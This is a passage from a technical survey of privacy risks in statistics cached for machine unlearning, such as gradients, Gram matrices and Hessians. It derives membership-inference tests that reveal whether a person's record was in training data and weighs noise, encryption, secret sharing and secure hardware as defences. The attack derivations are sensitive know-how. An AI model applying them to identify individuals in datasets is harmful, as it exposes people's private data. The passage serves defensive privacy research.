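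Homer and colleagues tested mixtures of DNA from 41 and 47 people, some diluted with DNA from 184 others. They identified every contributor they tested for, including people who supplied well under 1 per cent of the DNA, with no false positives. The test separated contributors from other people just as well with only 50,000 SNPs. In mixtures of two people's DNA, it also gave positive results for the contributors' parents and children, whose scores were about midway between contributors' and strangers' scores.

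These results mattered for medical research because many studies published the frequencies of SNPs among patients with a disease. Anyone with a person's genetic data could use these frequencies to test whether that person was one of the patients. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, responded by restricting access to such data, according to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*.

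### Why many weak clues add up

A simpler test makes it possible to calculate how strong this kind of evidence is. Suppose that $n$ independent records each have $d$ independent entries, with mean $\mu_j$ and variance 1 for entry $j$. The attacker knows the means and has the average of the records, $q$. To test a candidate $y$, the attacker computes the inner product

$$s(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (y_j - \mu_j)(q_j - \mu_j)$$

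If the candidate was not in the data, each term has mean 0 and variance $1/n$. The score then has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the candidate was in the data, $q$ contains $y/n$, which raises the score by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(y_j-\mu_j)^2 \approx \frac{d}{n}$$

This increase puts a member's score about $\sqrt{d/n}$ standard deviations above a non-member's. With a million entries and 10,000 records, the standard deviation is 10 and the increase is 100, so the gap is 10 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the two scores would misclassify about three people in ten million.

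In the same example, the attacker cannot reconstruct any single entry of the record, because the candidate moves each average by about 0.0001, while chance moves it by about 0.01. The attacker can still detect membership by adding up a million of these tiny effects.

Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, show that the gap is proportional to the candidate's distance from the population mean, with each entry measured in standard deviations. They also analyze an attacker who has only a similar record. If half of the variation matches, as it does between a parent and a child, the expected score is half as large, which fits the midway scores that Homer and colleagues observed for relatives.

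For feature averages, the gap is often small. With an average of 512 features over 50,000 records, the gap is $\sqrt{512/50{,}000} \approx 0.1$ standard deviations, so a guess about whether a record was included would be right about 52 per cent of the time.

### Tracing people through noisy averages

Real attackers don't know the population means and may not have exact averages. With exact averages, a reference sample about as large as the dataset is enough, as Sankararaman and colleagues proved in 2009. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, go further with an attack that works on distorted averages and needs only one reference person, $z$, from the same population. Each record consists of $d$ attributes coded as −1 or 1, and the attacker declares the candidate a member if

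$$\sum_j y_j q_j - \sum_j z_j q_j > \sqrt{8d\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

The chance of wrongly declaring a non-member a member is at most $\delta$, however the organisation produced $q$. This holds if the candidate and the reference person are independent draws from the same population, with independent attributes.

Without the population means, the attack needs many more attributes. Chance differences between $y$ and $z$ shift the score by about $\sqrt d$, while membership still shifts it by only about $d/n$. The attack therefore needs $d$ to be larger than about $n^2$, compared with about $n$ when it has exact averages and a large reference sample. For 10,000 people, it needs roughly 100 million attributes instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

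In general, Dwork and colleagues guarantee only that the attack finds at least one member. But if the published averages depend on the data only through the true averages, the attack finds each member with probability at least $1-\delta$. A cache made of an exact sum plus random noise meets this condition. The theorem also requires the noise to be moderate and the attribute frequencies to vary enough that an operator couldn't guess them without the data.

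### Applying the test to gradients

The ResNet-18 gradient that RELOAD stores has about 11.2 million entries and covers 50,000 records. The formula $\sqrt{d/n}$ would put a member's score 15 standard deviations above a non-member's, but this is far too high, because it assumes that the entries are independent. In real networks, many entries rise and fall together, and most of the variation lies in relatively few directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, the same derivation gives a gap of $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}/n}$, where

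$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This effective dimension equals $d$ only if all the variances are equal. If 1,000 directions shared the variance equally and the rest had almost none, the gap would be 0.14 standard deviations instead of 15, and the attacker would guess correctly about 53 per cent of the time. Nobody appears to have measured the effective dimension of a gradient cached for unlearning.

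An attacker can do better by dividing each direction by its own standard deviation, so that weak directions count as much as strong ones. To do this, the attacker must estimate how all the entries vary together, and a sample of reference records covers at most as many directions as it has records. Azize and Basu's analysis assumes independent entries, so it does not show how well this would work.

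Training creates another problem for the attacker, because the derivation treats the parameters as fixed in advance, but the records helped determine them. In the extreme case of an exact minimum, the stored sum is zero no matter who was in the data.

A saved training history reveals much more about who was in the data than a final sum does. It contains gradients from early in training, when the parameters have barely adapted to any record, and each gradient covers only one batch. With batches of 32 and the same 1,000 directions, the gap would be $\sqrt{1{,}000/32}$, or 5.6 standard deviations.

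*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) provides the closest experimental evidence. Its attacker receives the average gradient of each training batch and uses an estimate of the gradients' distribution to judge whether a candidate record contributed. This attack outperformed the others in the comparison, including one that uses only the loss. A practical attacker learned little more from five training steps than from one. The results apply fairly directly to a training history but provide little evidence about a sum over a whole dataset.

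### An exact test for Gram matrices

A Gram matrix can rule people out with certainty. Let $S = X^TX$. If $x$ is one of the records, then $S - xx^T$ is the Gram matrix of the other records, so for any vector $v$

$$v^T(S - xx^T)v = \sum_{\text{other records}} (x_i^Tv)^2 \ge 0$$

Choosing $v = S^{-1}x$ and writing $h = x^TS^{-1}x$ turns this into $h - h^2 \ge 0$. A record can therefore be in the data only if

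$$x^T(X^TX)^{-1}x \le 1$$

For example, suppose the stored matrix has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The candidate (0, 2) scores $2^2/1 = 4$ and cannot be in the data, because the squares of the second feature add up to only 1 over all the records, and this candidate alone would contribute 4. The candidate (1, 0) scores $1^2/4 = 0.25$ and remains possible.

Statisticians call this score the leverage of a record and use it to find records that strongly influence a regression. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) also gives a version for logistic regression, which replaces the Gram matrix with the Hessian and multiplies the score by the record's weight in the Hessian. The proof above also holds for this version, so the same test works on a stored Hessian of a logistic regression.

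The test excludes more people when there are fewer records per feature. The members' scores always add up to the number of features, $p$, so with $n$ records they average $p/n$. If the features are normally distributed with mean zero, non-members average $p/(n-p-1)$. With 512 features and 600 records, members average 0.85 and non-members 5.9, so the test excludes nearly every non-member. With 50,000 records, both averages are about 0.01, and the test excludes only people with very unusual features.

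Passing the test does not usually prove membership. An exception is a score of exactly 1, which rarely happens by chance when the features are continuous. The only person in the data with some feature, such as a rare disease, always scores exactly 1. A candidate record that has the disease but the wrong age scores more than 1.

### Fewer records than features

If there are fewer records than features, the Gram matrix has no inverse, but it reveals even more about membership. The records lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are features, and the matrix determines that subspace. A candidate outside it cannot be in the data. For example, if an analytic continual learner has 10,000 features and 5,000 records, all the records lie in a subspace of at most 5,000 dimensions. A typical new person's feature vector would fall well outside it.

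A mixture of members also lies in the space, but a version of the leverage score can detect most mixtures. This version uses the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only within the space. If no record is a combination of the others, each member scores exactly 1 and the average of two members scores 0.5.

The test is less reliable for data with few possible values. If a table holds only yes-or-no answers, someone outside it may have the same answers as a patient in it, and no test on the matrix can tell them apart.

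### Testing a whole list of people

The inner-product test has to contend with chance because the attacker doesn't know the other records. Some attackers do have a list that includes everyone who might be in the data, such as a hospital's register of patients. For a stored Gram matrix, they can write one unknown $m_i$ for each person on the list, equal to 1 for members and 0 for others, and solve

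$$\sum_i m_i\,x_i x_i^T = X^TX$$

Suppose that the list contains the records (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and that the stored matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entry gives $m_3 = 1$, and the diagonal entries give $m_1 + m_3 = 2$ and $m_2 + m_3 = 1$. So the first and third people were in the data and the second was not.

With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, each of which gives one equation. If the operator used the records of 50,000 of the 100,000 patients in a register, there are more equations than unknowns. The leverage test would exclude hardly anyone, but solving the equations could reveal whether each patient was included. The same approach applies to a summed gradient, which gives 11.2 million equations for a ResNet-18.

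The attack could fail if the list omits some members, because their contributions add an unexplained remainder to the equations. It could also fail because some people's contributions may be so similar, or so small, that rounding hides the difference. This is a particular problem for gradients of records that the model predicts almost perfectly. Nobody appears to have tried the attack on a cache.

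*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) uses a related equation to attack trained models. Theory suggests that, after long training, the parameters of some networks are approximately a weighted sum of gradients from the training records. Each gradient describes how a record's distance from the decision boundary depends on the parameters. The attacker calculates this gradient for every candidate on a list and looks for the weights that best reproduce the model's parameters. Candidates with large weights are probably members. A summed gradient would be easier to attack in one respect, because each member's weight is exactly 1 and the equation does not depend on an approximate theory.

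### Using curvature to attack a model

Other attacks on trained models use the Hessian. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, propose one that knows the model, the training settings and every training record except the candidate. If $g$ is the candidate's gradient and $g_0$ is the sum of the other records' gradients divided by $n$, the main parts of its score are, up to constant factors,

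$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (H^{-1}g_0)\cdot(H^{-1}g)$$

The first part estimates how strongly the candidate could have moved the parameters. The second compares the candidate's influence with that of the other records. Near a minimum, a member's gradient and the sum of the other members' gradients cancel, so they point in opposite directions, while a non-member's gradient has no such relationship to the training records' gradients.

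Suri and colleagues compared their attack with LiRA, a leading attack that trains many imitation models with and without each candidate record. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, their attack identified 13.7 per cent of members while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of non-members, compared with 4.7 per cent for LiRA. The two attacks were much closer on images, and LiRA did slightly better against a model that separates odd from even handwritten digits.

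The next table gives results for a smaller version of Purchase-100 and a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. The last two columns give the percentage of members identified at the stated false positive rate.

| What the attack uses | AUC | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's loss | 0.589 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| Hessian and candidate's gradient | 0.591 | 1.04 | 0.09 |
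| The same, plus the other records' gradients | 0.779 | 17.61 | 16.65 |
| Full attack | 0.791 | 20.09 | 19.09 |
| Full attack, knowing 90% of the other records | 0.733 | 13.53 | 4.17 |
| Full attack, knowing 20% of the other records | 0.577 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| LiRA | 0.743 | 9.56 | 2.79 |

### What a stored Hessian would add

Computing the Hessian is the slowest part of the attack. Suri and colleagues needed 43 minutes to prepare it for a two-layer network, and then 0.16 seconds to test each candidate. An approximate version that never builds the matrix took 85 seconds per candidate, so building the matrix takes less time overall when there are more than about 30 candidates. An attacker who found the Hessian in a cache could skip the preparation.

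That saving would help an insider who holds the rest of the data, but they could compute the Hessian anyway. If they also had RELOAD's cache, they could do the same subtraction that RELOAD uses for deletion and wouldn't need the attack.

A thief who has only the model could not compute the Hessian, so stealing it provides new information, but the table suggests that it would be of little use in this attack. The AUC was 0.589 with the loss alone and only 0.591 with the Hessian and the candidate's own gradient. Most of the attack's strength comes from the other records' gradients, and losing even a tenth of those records cut its success at a 0.1 per cent false positive rate by more than three quarters. A stolen sum of gradients could not replace them, because the thief could not tell whether it already included the candidate's gradient.

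A stored Hessian may still reveal who was in the data. Suri and colleagues derive their score by assuming the Hessian is the same with or without the candidate, so their attack ignores any trace the candidate left in the matrix. The leverage test uses that trace. All the results in the table concern models, and nobody appears to have tested membership attacks on a Hessian stored for unlearning.

### Success at low false-positive rates

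Attacks with similar scores on an average measure such as the AUC can differ greatly in how many members they identify with few false alarms. Golbari and colleagues tested attackers who did not know how the model was trained or how many images on the list were members. The list contained 25,000 members and 55,000 other images from CIFAR-10. Their own attack had about the same AUC as LiRA and an attack based on curvature (0.80 or 0.81). At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, which allows about five false alarms, their attack identified 2.76 per cent of the members, or about 690. LiRA identified about 140 and the curvature attack about 13.

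The ranking of the attacks depends on what the attacker knows. On CINIC-10, a larger set of similar images, LiRA identified 7.59 per cent of members at this false-positive rate when the attacker had full knowledge of the training settings and the data, compared with 3.67 per cent for the attack by Golbari and colleagues. Without that knowledge, LiRA identified 2.27 per cent and the Golbari attack identified 5.32 per cent.

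The inner-product test shows that a cache could be nearly harmless on average and still expose some people. If the gap is half a standard deviation for a typical member, a threshold that flags 0.1 per cent of non-members flags about 0.5 per cent of typical members. For a member four times as far from the mean, the gap is two standard deviations and the chance of detection is about 14 per cent.

Operators can look for such people before they discard the raw data. Dorseuil and colleagues estimate each record's exposure through a trained model by combining its leverage in the last layer with the size of the model's error on it. On CIFAR-10, the top-scoring 5 per cent of records included 63 per cent of the records most vulnerable to LiRA (the top 1 per cent). Ranking by loss alone captured 54 per cent. Computing the scores took at most a thousandth of the time needed to train LiRA's 200 imitation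 models. The scores measure exposure through the model, but the leverage part also indicates who stands out in a stored Gram matrix. Dorseuil and colleagues warn against simply removing the most exposed records, because this often exposes other people instead.

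## What noise and encryption cost

An operator can protect a stored statistic by adding random noise to it or by encrypting it. Noise makes the statistic less accurate, and so less informative to everyone, including the operator. Encryption leaves it exact but limits who can read it, and its main drawback is the extra time and memory it requires.

### Noise for a stored sum

To make a sum differentially private, the operator first limits how much any one record can contribute. This is called clipping. If a record's contribution $v_i$ is longer than a chosen limit $C$, the operator scales it down to length $C$:

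$$\bar v_i = v_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\right)$$

The operator then adds up the clipped contributions and adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry of the total, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Adding or removing one record changes the clipped sum by at most $C$, and noise of this size makes the change hard to detect. The formula applies when $\varepsilon$ is below 1. Some researchers, including Hanada and colleagues, instead compare datasets that differ by replacing one record with another. The sum can then change by up to $2C$, so the general formula requires twice as much noise.

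With $C = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.7. This does not depend on the number of records, so the noise matters less as the total grows. It matters more for deletion methods that need the small part of the total that came from the deleted records than for methods that need the total itself.

### A noisy gradient

RELOAD's cached gradient for a ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million entries. Noise of 9.7 per entry has a length of about $9.7 \times \sqrt{11.2\text{ million}} \approx 32{,}000$, while one clipped record's contribution has a length of at most 1.

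When RELOAD subtracts the retain set's gradient from the cache, all the noise remains. Even if the operator deleted 5,000 images whose gradients all pointed in the same direction, the result would have a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to the true forget-set gradient. For one image, the similarity would be about 0.00003. The gradient ascent step would then move the parameters in an almost random direction, and the reset step would choose parameters almost at random. RELOAD would do little more than reset a random tenth of the network and retrain the network on the retain set.

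The ratio of 32,000 to 1 overstates how well the noise protects people, because it uses the noise's total length. An attacker who knows every other record and has a candidate for the last one can ignore the noise in every direction except that of the candidate's gradient. In that direction, the record contributes at most 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 9.7. The attacker would guess correctly whether the record was included about 52 per cent of the time, so the protection is still strong.

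A larger training set would not help the operator, because neither the noise nor the deleted record's contribution changes with the number of retained records. The operator could reduce the noise until its total length matched one record's gradient, but the noise would then be about 32,000 times too weak for the chosen guarantee. An operator who does not have the deleted record is trying to recover the same vector as the attacker, so noise that hides the vector from the attacker largely hides it from the operator too.

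Clipping requires the operator to compute each record's gradient separately and clip the retained records' gradients in the same way before subtracting them. Batch normalisation makes this difficult.

### A noisy Gram matrix

Suppose a linear model has 100 features and 50,000 training records, each with a feature vector $x$ of length 1. Each record adds $xx^T$ to the Gram matrix. The squared entries of $xx^T$ sum to 1, so $C = 1$ requires no clipping.

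The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix give the curvature of the loss along its main directions. They add up to 50,000 and average 500. If the operator adds symmetric noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 per entry, the curvature in any direction changes by at most about 190, which is the spectral norm of the noise.

If every eigenvalue were 500, the noise would change the deletion step by about a fifth in a typical direction. With 500,000 records, the average eigenvalue would be 5,000 and the error about 2 per cent. The operator can get the same guarantee with less distortion by drawing separate noise for every entry and then averaging the noise matrix with its transpose, as Hanada and colleagues do. In this example, that lowers the noise matrix's spectral norm to about 137.

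The Gram matrix remains useful with noise added because the operator has the deleted record and can subtract $xx^T$ exactly. The noise affects only the large remainder, which the operator uses to decide how far to move the parameters. RELOAD, by contrast, uses its cache to find the deleted record's own contribution. A cache can therefore be both private and useful if it supplies only curvature, but not if it has to reveal a single record's gradient.

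Real data are harder to handle because their eigenvalues are very uneven. If the true curvature in some direction is below 190, the noisy matrix may have curvature near zero or even negative in that direction. Inverting the matrix then gives a step that is huge or backwards. The usual remedy is to penalize large parameters about as strongly as the noise, but this moves the model away from the best fit.

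Protecting people who leave the dataset takes more noise. If the operator adds noise only once, it cancels when someone subtracts one version from another. Drawing fresh noise for each version prevents this, but with 100 versions, each needs about ten times as much noise to give the same overall protection. The noise in this example would then have a spectral norm of about 1,900, nearly four times the average eigenvalue.

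### Measured costs in regression

Hanada and colleagues measured the cost of noise in a linear mixed model, a regression that gives each clinic its own baseline. Each clinic sends its summary statistics once, with Gaussian noise. They set the noise by a baseline value $\varepsilon_0$ and let the actual parameter grow with the number of columns, $p$:

$$\varepsilon = 2p\,\varepsilon_0$$

They first tested whether noise stopped their reconstruction of binary tables. At $\varepsilon_0 = 8$ or lower, the attack almost never recovered a whole table. But for three columns, $\varepsilon_0 = 8$ means $\varepsilon = 48$, which guarantees almost no privacy. The noise in that test has a standard deviation of about 0.39, enough to push a count to the wrong whole number about one time in five. The attack rounds each entry before searching for a table, so a few wrong counts can make it fail. An attacker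 who chose the likeliest of all possible tables would probably do better.

They also simulated regressions with six covariates and checked whether the reported standard errors matched the real spread of the estimates. For one coefficient, the table gives the average reported standard error divided by the real spread, so the correct value is 1.

| Clinics | No noise | $\varepsilon_0=4$ ($\varepsilon=48$) | $\varepsilon_0=8$ ($\varepsilon=96$) | $\varepsilon_0=12$ ($\varepsilon=144$) | $\varepsilon_0=16$ ($\varepsilon=192$) |
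|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 | 1,349 | 1,206 | 308 | 49 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1,556 | 298 | 19.6 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 1,095 | 33.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 409 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The standard errors were unusable at $\varepsilon = 48$, even with 200 clinics. When Hanada and colleagues added noise for only the three most sensitive covariates, 50 clinics were enough at $\varepsilon_0 = 8$, but the other three covariates had no protection.

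The noise affected the results much less on real COVID-19 test data from 88 clinics. At $\varepsilon_0 = 4$, it moved the estimated coefficients by less than 0.05 in total and made the standard errors at most 1.5 times as large. One likely reason is that the clinics averaged 176 patients each, compared with about 20 in the simulations. With four covariates, however, $\varepsilon$ was at least 32.

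The protection may also be weaker than the stated $\varepsilon$ for large clinics. Besides its Gram matrix, each clinic sends the products of its column totals. If 100 patients in a clinic tested positive, the square of that total is 10,000, and removing one of them lowers it by 199, while the matching entry of the Gram matrix falls by only 1. Hanada and colleagues calculate the noise for the Gram matrix and describe using the same calibration throughout, which would leave the products of totals with too little noise.

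For many purposes, the fair comparison for privacy-protected statistics is with having no statistics. Mann, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2024, *Combining Observational and Experimental Data for Causal Inference Considering Data Privacy*) studied whether confidential records could improve the results of a randomised trial without leaving the organisation that holds them. Their methods need only summaries of the records, such as the averages of patients' characteristics or a model that predicts outcomes. In simulations, summaries altered to protect privacy could still give better estimates than the trial alone.

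### Noise against gradient inversion

Most measurements of noise on gradients come from federated learning. Ren and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with five inversion methods. The table gives SSIM, which measures how similar a reconstruction is to the original image, where 1 means identical. CI-Net was the strongest attack with no defence.

| Defence | Test accuracy (%) | Average similarity, five attacks | Similarity, CI-Net |
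|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.21 | 0.546 | 0.987 |
| Zeroing the smallest 90% of entries | 89.66 | 0.220 | 0.851 |
| Gaussian noise, scale 0.001 | 87.09 | 0.455 | 0.944 |
| Gaussian noise, scale 0.004 | 85.06 | 0.174 | 0.293 |
| NODE (perpendicular noise) | 90.30 | 0.096 | 0.242 |

The weaker noise lowered accuracy by four points and barely affected CI-Net. The stronger noise lowered it by six points and stopped most of the reconstruction. For a single gradient of length 1, achieving the guarantee in the earlier examples would take more than 2,000 times as much noise as the stronger setting. Noise can therefore defeat known attacks at levels far too low to provide a useful guarantee, but a better attack might still succeed.

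These accuracy losses do not apply directly to a cache. In federated learning, the noisy gradients train the model, so the noise affects every step. An operator who adds noise to a stored gradient after training leaves the current model unchanged, and the noise reduces accuracy only when the operator uses that gradient to handle a deletion request. Ren and Zhang also find that fixed noise does more damage late in training, when gradients are small, and a cached gradient comes from the end of training.

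Noise also disrupts the algebra behind some attacks. Bouros and Liavas point out that an attacker may no longer be able to work out the exact batch size from a perturbed gradient. Dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient also becomes unreliable when the bias gradient is close to zero, so their attack relies more on neurons with larger bias gradients.

NODE, Ren and Zhang's own method, adds noise only at right angles to the gradient, in proportion to the gradient's length. In the setting shown in the table, the noisy gradient always has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the true gradient, so training still moves downhill.

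Ren and Zhang conclude that NODE has the same differential-privacy budget as ordinary Gaussian noise. This cannot be right under the usual definition, because at this setting the protected gradient is always five times as long as the true one. If the true gradient has length 10 without a certain record and 10.1 with it, the protected gradient has length 50 or 50.5, and anyone who knows the other records can tell from the length whether that record was included.

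NODE would be a poor choice for RELOAD's cache in any case. Its noise shrinks with the total gradient, which can be close to zero at the end of training even when individual gradients are large. If the total gradient has length 0.1, the noise has length 0.5, and an insider who subtracted the retain set's gradient could still make out a forgotten record's gradient of length 1. Ren and Zhang's theorem excludes this case by assuming that no record's gradient is much longer than the average gradient.

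### Noise during training

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much accuracy SISA loses when noise stops their attack. Each shard's model tends to be overconfident about its training records, so the attacker guesses each record's shard by finding the model most confident in the correct label. The attacker then deletes the records that seem to belong to half of the shards. If those shards' models become less accurate than the others more than half the time, the system is behaving differently from one that retrains with a new random division.

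The attack was tested with two and six shards and with different amounts of noise added to the training gradients. Modest noise brought the result so close to 50 per cent that no difference could be detected, and model accuracy fell only modestly, but this is evidence about only one attack.

Their formal guarantee is more expensive because it limits how many predictions the system can publish before it has to retrain every model. If each prediction uses a privacy budget of $\varepsilon'$ and the total budget is $\varepsilon$, the limit is

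$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\,\varepsilon'^2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the system can publish 27 predictions. If each prediction used a tenth as much of the privacy budget ($\varepsilon' = 0.001$), the system could publish about 2,700. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not give useful parameters in most realistic settings. They recommend that companies publish the parameters of any deletion guarantee, because a weak guarantee can sound as good as a strong one.

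### Rounding the cache

Rounding also makes a cache less precise. Newatia and colleagues stored RELOAD's gradient in half precision, reducing it from about 45 megabytes to 22, and then deleted 6,000 CIFAR-10 images. All reported results matched those from the full-precision gradient, including a gap of 0.46 percentage points from retraining in forget-set accuracy.

Half precision was chosen to save storage, and it provides little privacy. It changes a typical entry by about 0.02 per cent. If the cached gradient is 100 times as long as one record's gradient, the rounding error is about 2 per cent of that record's gradient. An insider who subtracts the retain set's gradient would barely notice this error. Rounding is also deterministic, so it gives no differential privacy. An attacker who knows the other records can compute the rounded gradient with and without a candidate record and see which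 one matches the cached gradient.

### Noise that protects only the released model

Many certified methods add noise without protecting the cache at all. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, add a random term to the training loss:

$$L_b(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + b^Tw$$

The vector $b$ is Gaussian noise. To delete a record, the operator takes a Newton step, which gets close to the new minimum but usually leaves a small gradient $r$. An observer could use this gradient to tell that the operator had not retrained the model. But the same parameters would be the exact minimum if the random vector had been $b - r$. If the noise is large compared with $r$, both vectors are about equally likely, so an observer cannot tell from the model which procedure produced it. Each deletion adds to the possible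 error, and the operator must retrain when the total reaches a set limit.

As in the method of Sekhari and colleagues, the noise only has to hide the error of the Newton step. If all the constants in their error bound equal 1 and there are 50,000 records, one deletion can move the parameters by about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, while the Newton step lands within $8 \times 10^{-10}$ of the retrained parameters. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise per parameter is about $8 \times 10^{-9}$. Across 7,850 parameters, the noise vector is still only about 1/29 as long as the largest change the deletion could cause. Someone who compares the models from before and after the deletion may therefore still see most of that change.

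The operator should destroy $b$ after training, because an insider who holds the retained records can use it to calculate the missing record's gradient exactly. Without $b$, the insider can recover that gradient only with some noise.

### Surrogate data instead of a cache

An operator might avoid the problem by not keeping any statistics from the training data. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, compute the Hessian from a surrogate dataset, such as public data that resemble the training data. With $n$ training records and $m$ deleted ones, they estimate the retain set's Hessian as

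$$\hat H_R = \frac{n H_{\text{surrogate}} - m H_U}{n - m}$$

where each $H$ is an average over its records. They then take a Newton step and add noise to the model they release. A thief who steals the surrogate Hessian learns little about the training records beyond what the model already reveals, since the records influence it only through the parameters. As with ADE, the operator still needs the forget set when a request arrives.

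The price is more noise on the model, because the surrogate's curvature may be wrong. Basaran and colleagues measure the mismatch by the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, which is 0 if the two sets come from the same distribution and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be lower and upper limits on the curvature, and let $g$ be the average gradient of the forget set. If the two datasets are equally large and $m$ is small compared with $n$, their bound on the extra error is about

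$$\frac{2\beta\,\mathrm{TV}}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{m\lVert g\rVert}{\alpha n}$$

The second fraction is a limit on how far deletion can move the parameters. The bound is therefore better than the one for leaving the model unchanged only if $\mathrm{TV}$ is below $\alpha/(2\beta)$. If the greatest curvature is ten times the least, $\mathrm{TV}$ must be below 5 per cent, which is a strict requirement for photographs or medical records.

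The bound describes the worst case, and the real error may be much smaller. A linear model, for example, needs only a surrogate with a similar Gram matrix, even if the records differ in other ways. But an operator who no longer has the training data cannot measure the distance directly. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the model and the surrogate data, and acknowledge that this may weaken the guarantee.

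### Encryption at rest

The simplest form of encryption protects the cache in storage. The operator encrypts the file, stores the key separately, and decrypts the file only to handle a deletion. Decryption returns exactly the same numbers, so the model loses no accuracy.

Encryption adds so little time and storage that there is little reason to leave any cache unencrypted. One core of a modern processor can encrypt more than a gigabyte per second with AES, the standard cipher, so RELOAD's 45-megabyte gradient takes less than a twentieth of a second. The encrypted file is only a few dozen bytes larger.

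Encryption at rest also helps the operator dispose of old versions if it encrypts each one with its own key. Destroying a version's key makes every backup of that version unreadable, including copies the operator has lost track of. Nobody can then compare that version with others, unless someone kept a copy of the key or the decrypted file.

A thief who steals only the encrypted file can still see its size. This hardly matters for a sum, whose size depends on the model, but a file of correction vectors grows with the number of people. For a model of 7,850 parameters, each vector takes 31,400 bytes, so dividing the file's size by 31,400 gives the number of people in it.

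### Computing on encrypted statistics

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. An operator could store an encrypted cache with a contractor, who would update it without being able to read it. Ren and Zhang describe homomorphic encryption and related methods as strong in theory but say they require a lot of computation and communication.

One drawback of encryption is the extra storage it requires. In CKKS, a common encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic, each number takes between 55 and 219 bytes at the standard settings for 128-bit security, depending on how many successive multiplications the scheme must support. RELOAD's gradient would grow from 45 megabytes to between 0.6 and 2.5 gigabytes.

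How long deletion takes depends on the method. Subtracting a record's feature moments takes only additions, which are fairly fast, and adding a stored correction vector to the parameters takes a single addition. A Newton step is slower because the contractor has to approximate the inverse of a matrix with many rounds of multiplication. RELOAD's subtraction and ascent step are easy, but ranking millions of parameters and then training the network on encrypted data would be extremely slow.

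Errors in these schemes come from rounding numbers and replacing operations such as division with approximate formulas, not from encryption itself. *BatchCrypt* (2020), a system for federated learning, rounds gradients and packs many of them into one large number before encrypting them. Compared with encrypting each gradient separately, this made training 23 to 93 times faster and reduced communication by a factor of 66 to 101. The rounding lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

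### Splitting a cache between servers

Secret sharing splits each number into random parts and gives each part to a different server. For example, a total of 30 can be split into 74 and 56. Each share looks random on its own, but adding them gives 130, and the remainder after dividing by 100 is the original 30.

To delete a record with the value 10, its owner splits it into 63 and 47. The first server subtracts 63 from 74 and gets 11. The second subtracts 47 from 56 and gets 9. The new total is 20, and neither server has seen the old total, the new total or the deleted value.

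Additions and subtractions are exact as long as the numbers fit the chosen format. With two servers and 64-bit shares, RELOAD's gradient takes up 179 megabytes in total, four times its normal size. Multiplication takes more work because the servers have to exchange messages, and the rounding that follows introduces small errors.

Secure aggregation combines secret sharing with random masks that cancel out, so a server can recover only the sum of what many devices send. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) measured how much extra data this requires. With 1,024 users and vectors of about a million 16-bit numbers, the protocol sent 1.73 times as much data as sending the vectors unprotected. With 16,384 users and about 17 million numbers, it sent 1.98 times as much. Secure aggregation protects individual contributions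 while the operator builds the cache, but the server still obtains the exact sum.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An operator could keep the decrypted cache there and allow the program to release only updated models. The program could also process deletion requests only in batches that cover at least a set number of people. The arithmetic is the same as on an ordinary processor, so the model loses no accuracy.

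The slowdown depends on the hardware. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) moved part of the work from a protected area to an ordinary graphics processor, which made private predictions 4 to 11 times faster than doing everything inside the protected area. Newer graphics processors have their own protected mode. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured an overhead below 7 per cent for most language-model queries, mainly from moving data on and off the processor. Both papers measured predictions rather than deletions, but subtracting gradients or moments uses similar arithmetic.

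Operators also have to trust the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from its protected areas by observing side effects such as timing. Deletion adds another risk if the program cannot tell whether its stored state is current, because a dishonest insider can then restore an old encrypted cache and run a different set of deletions on it. By comparing the resulting models, the insider could isolate one person even though the program never released the cache.

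### What encryption leaves exposed

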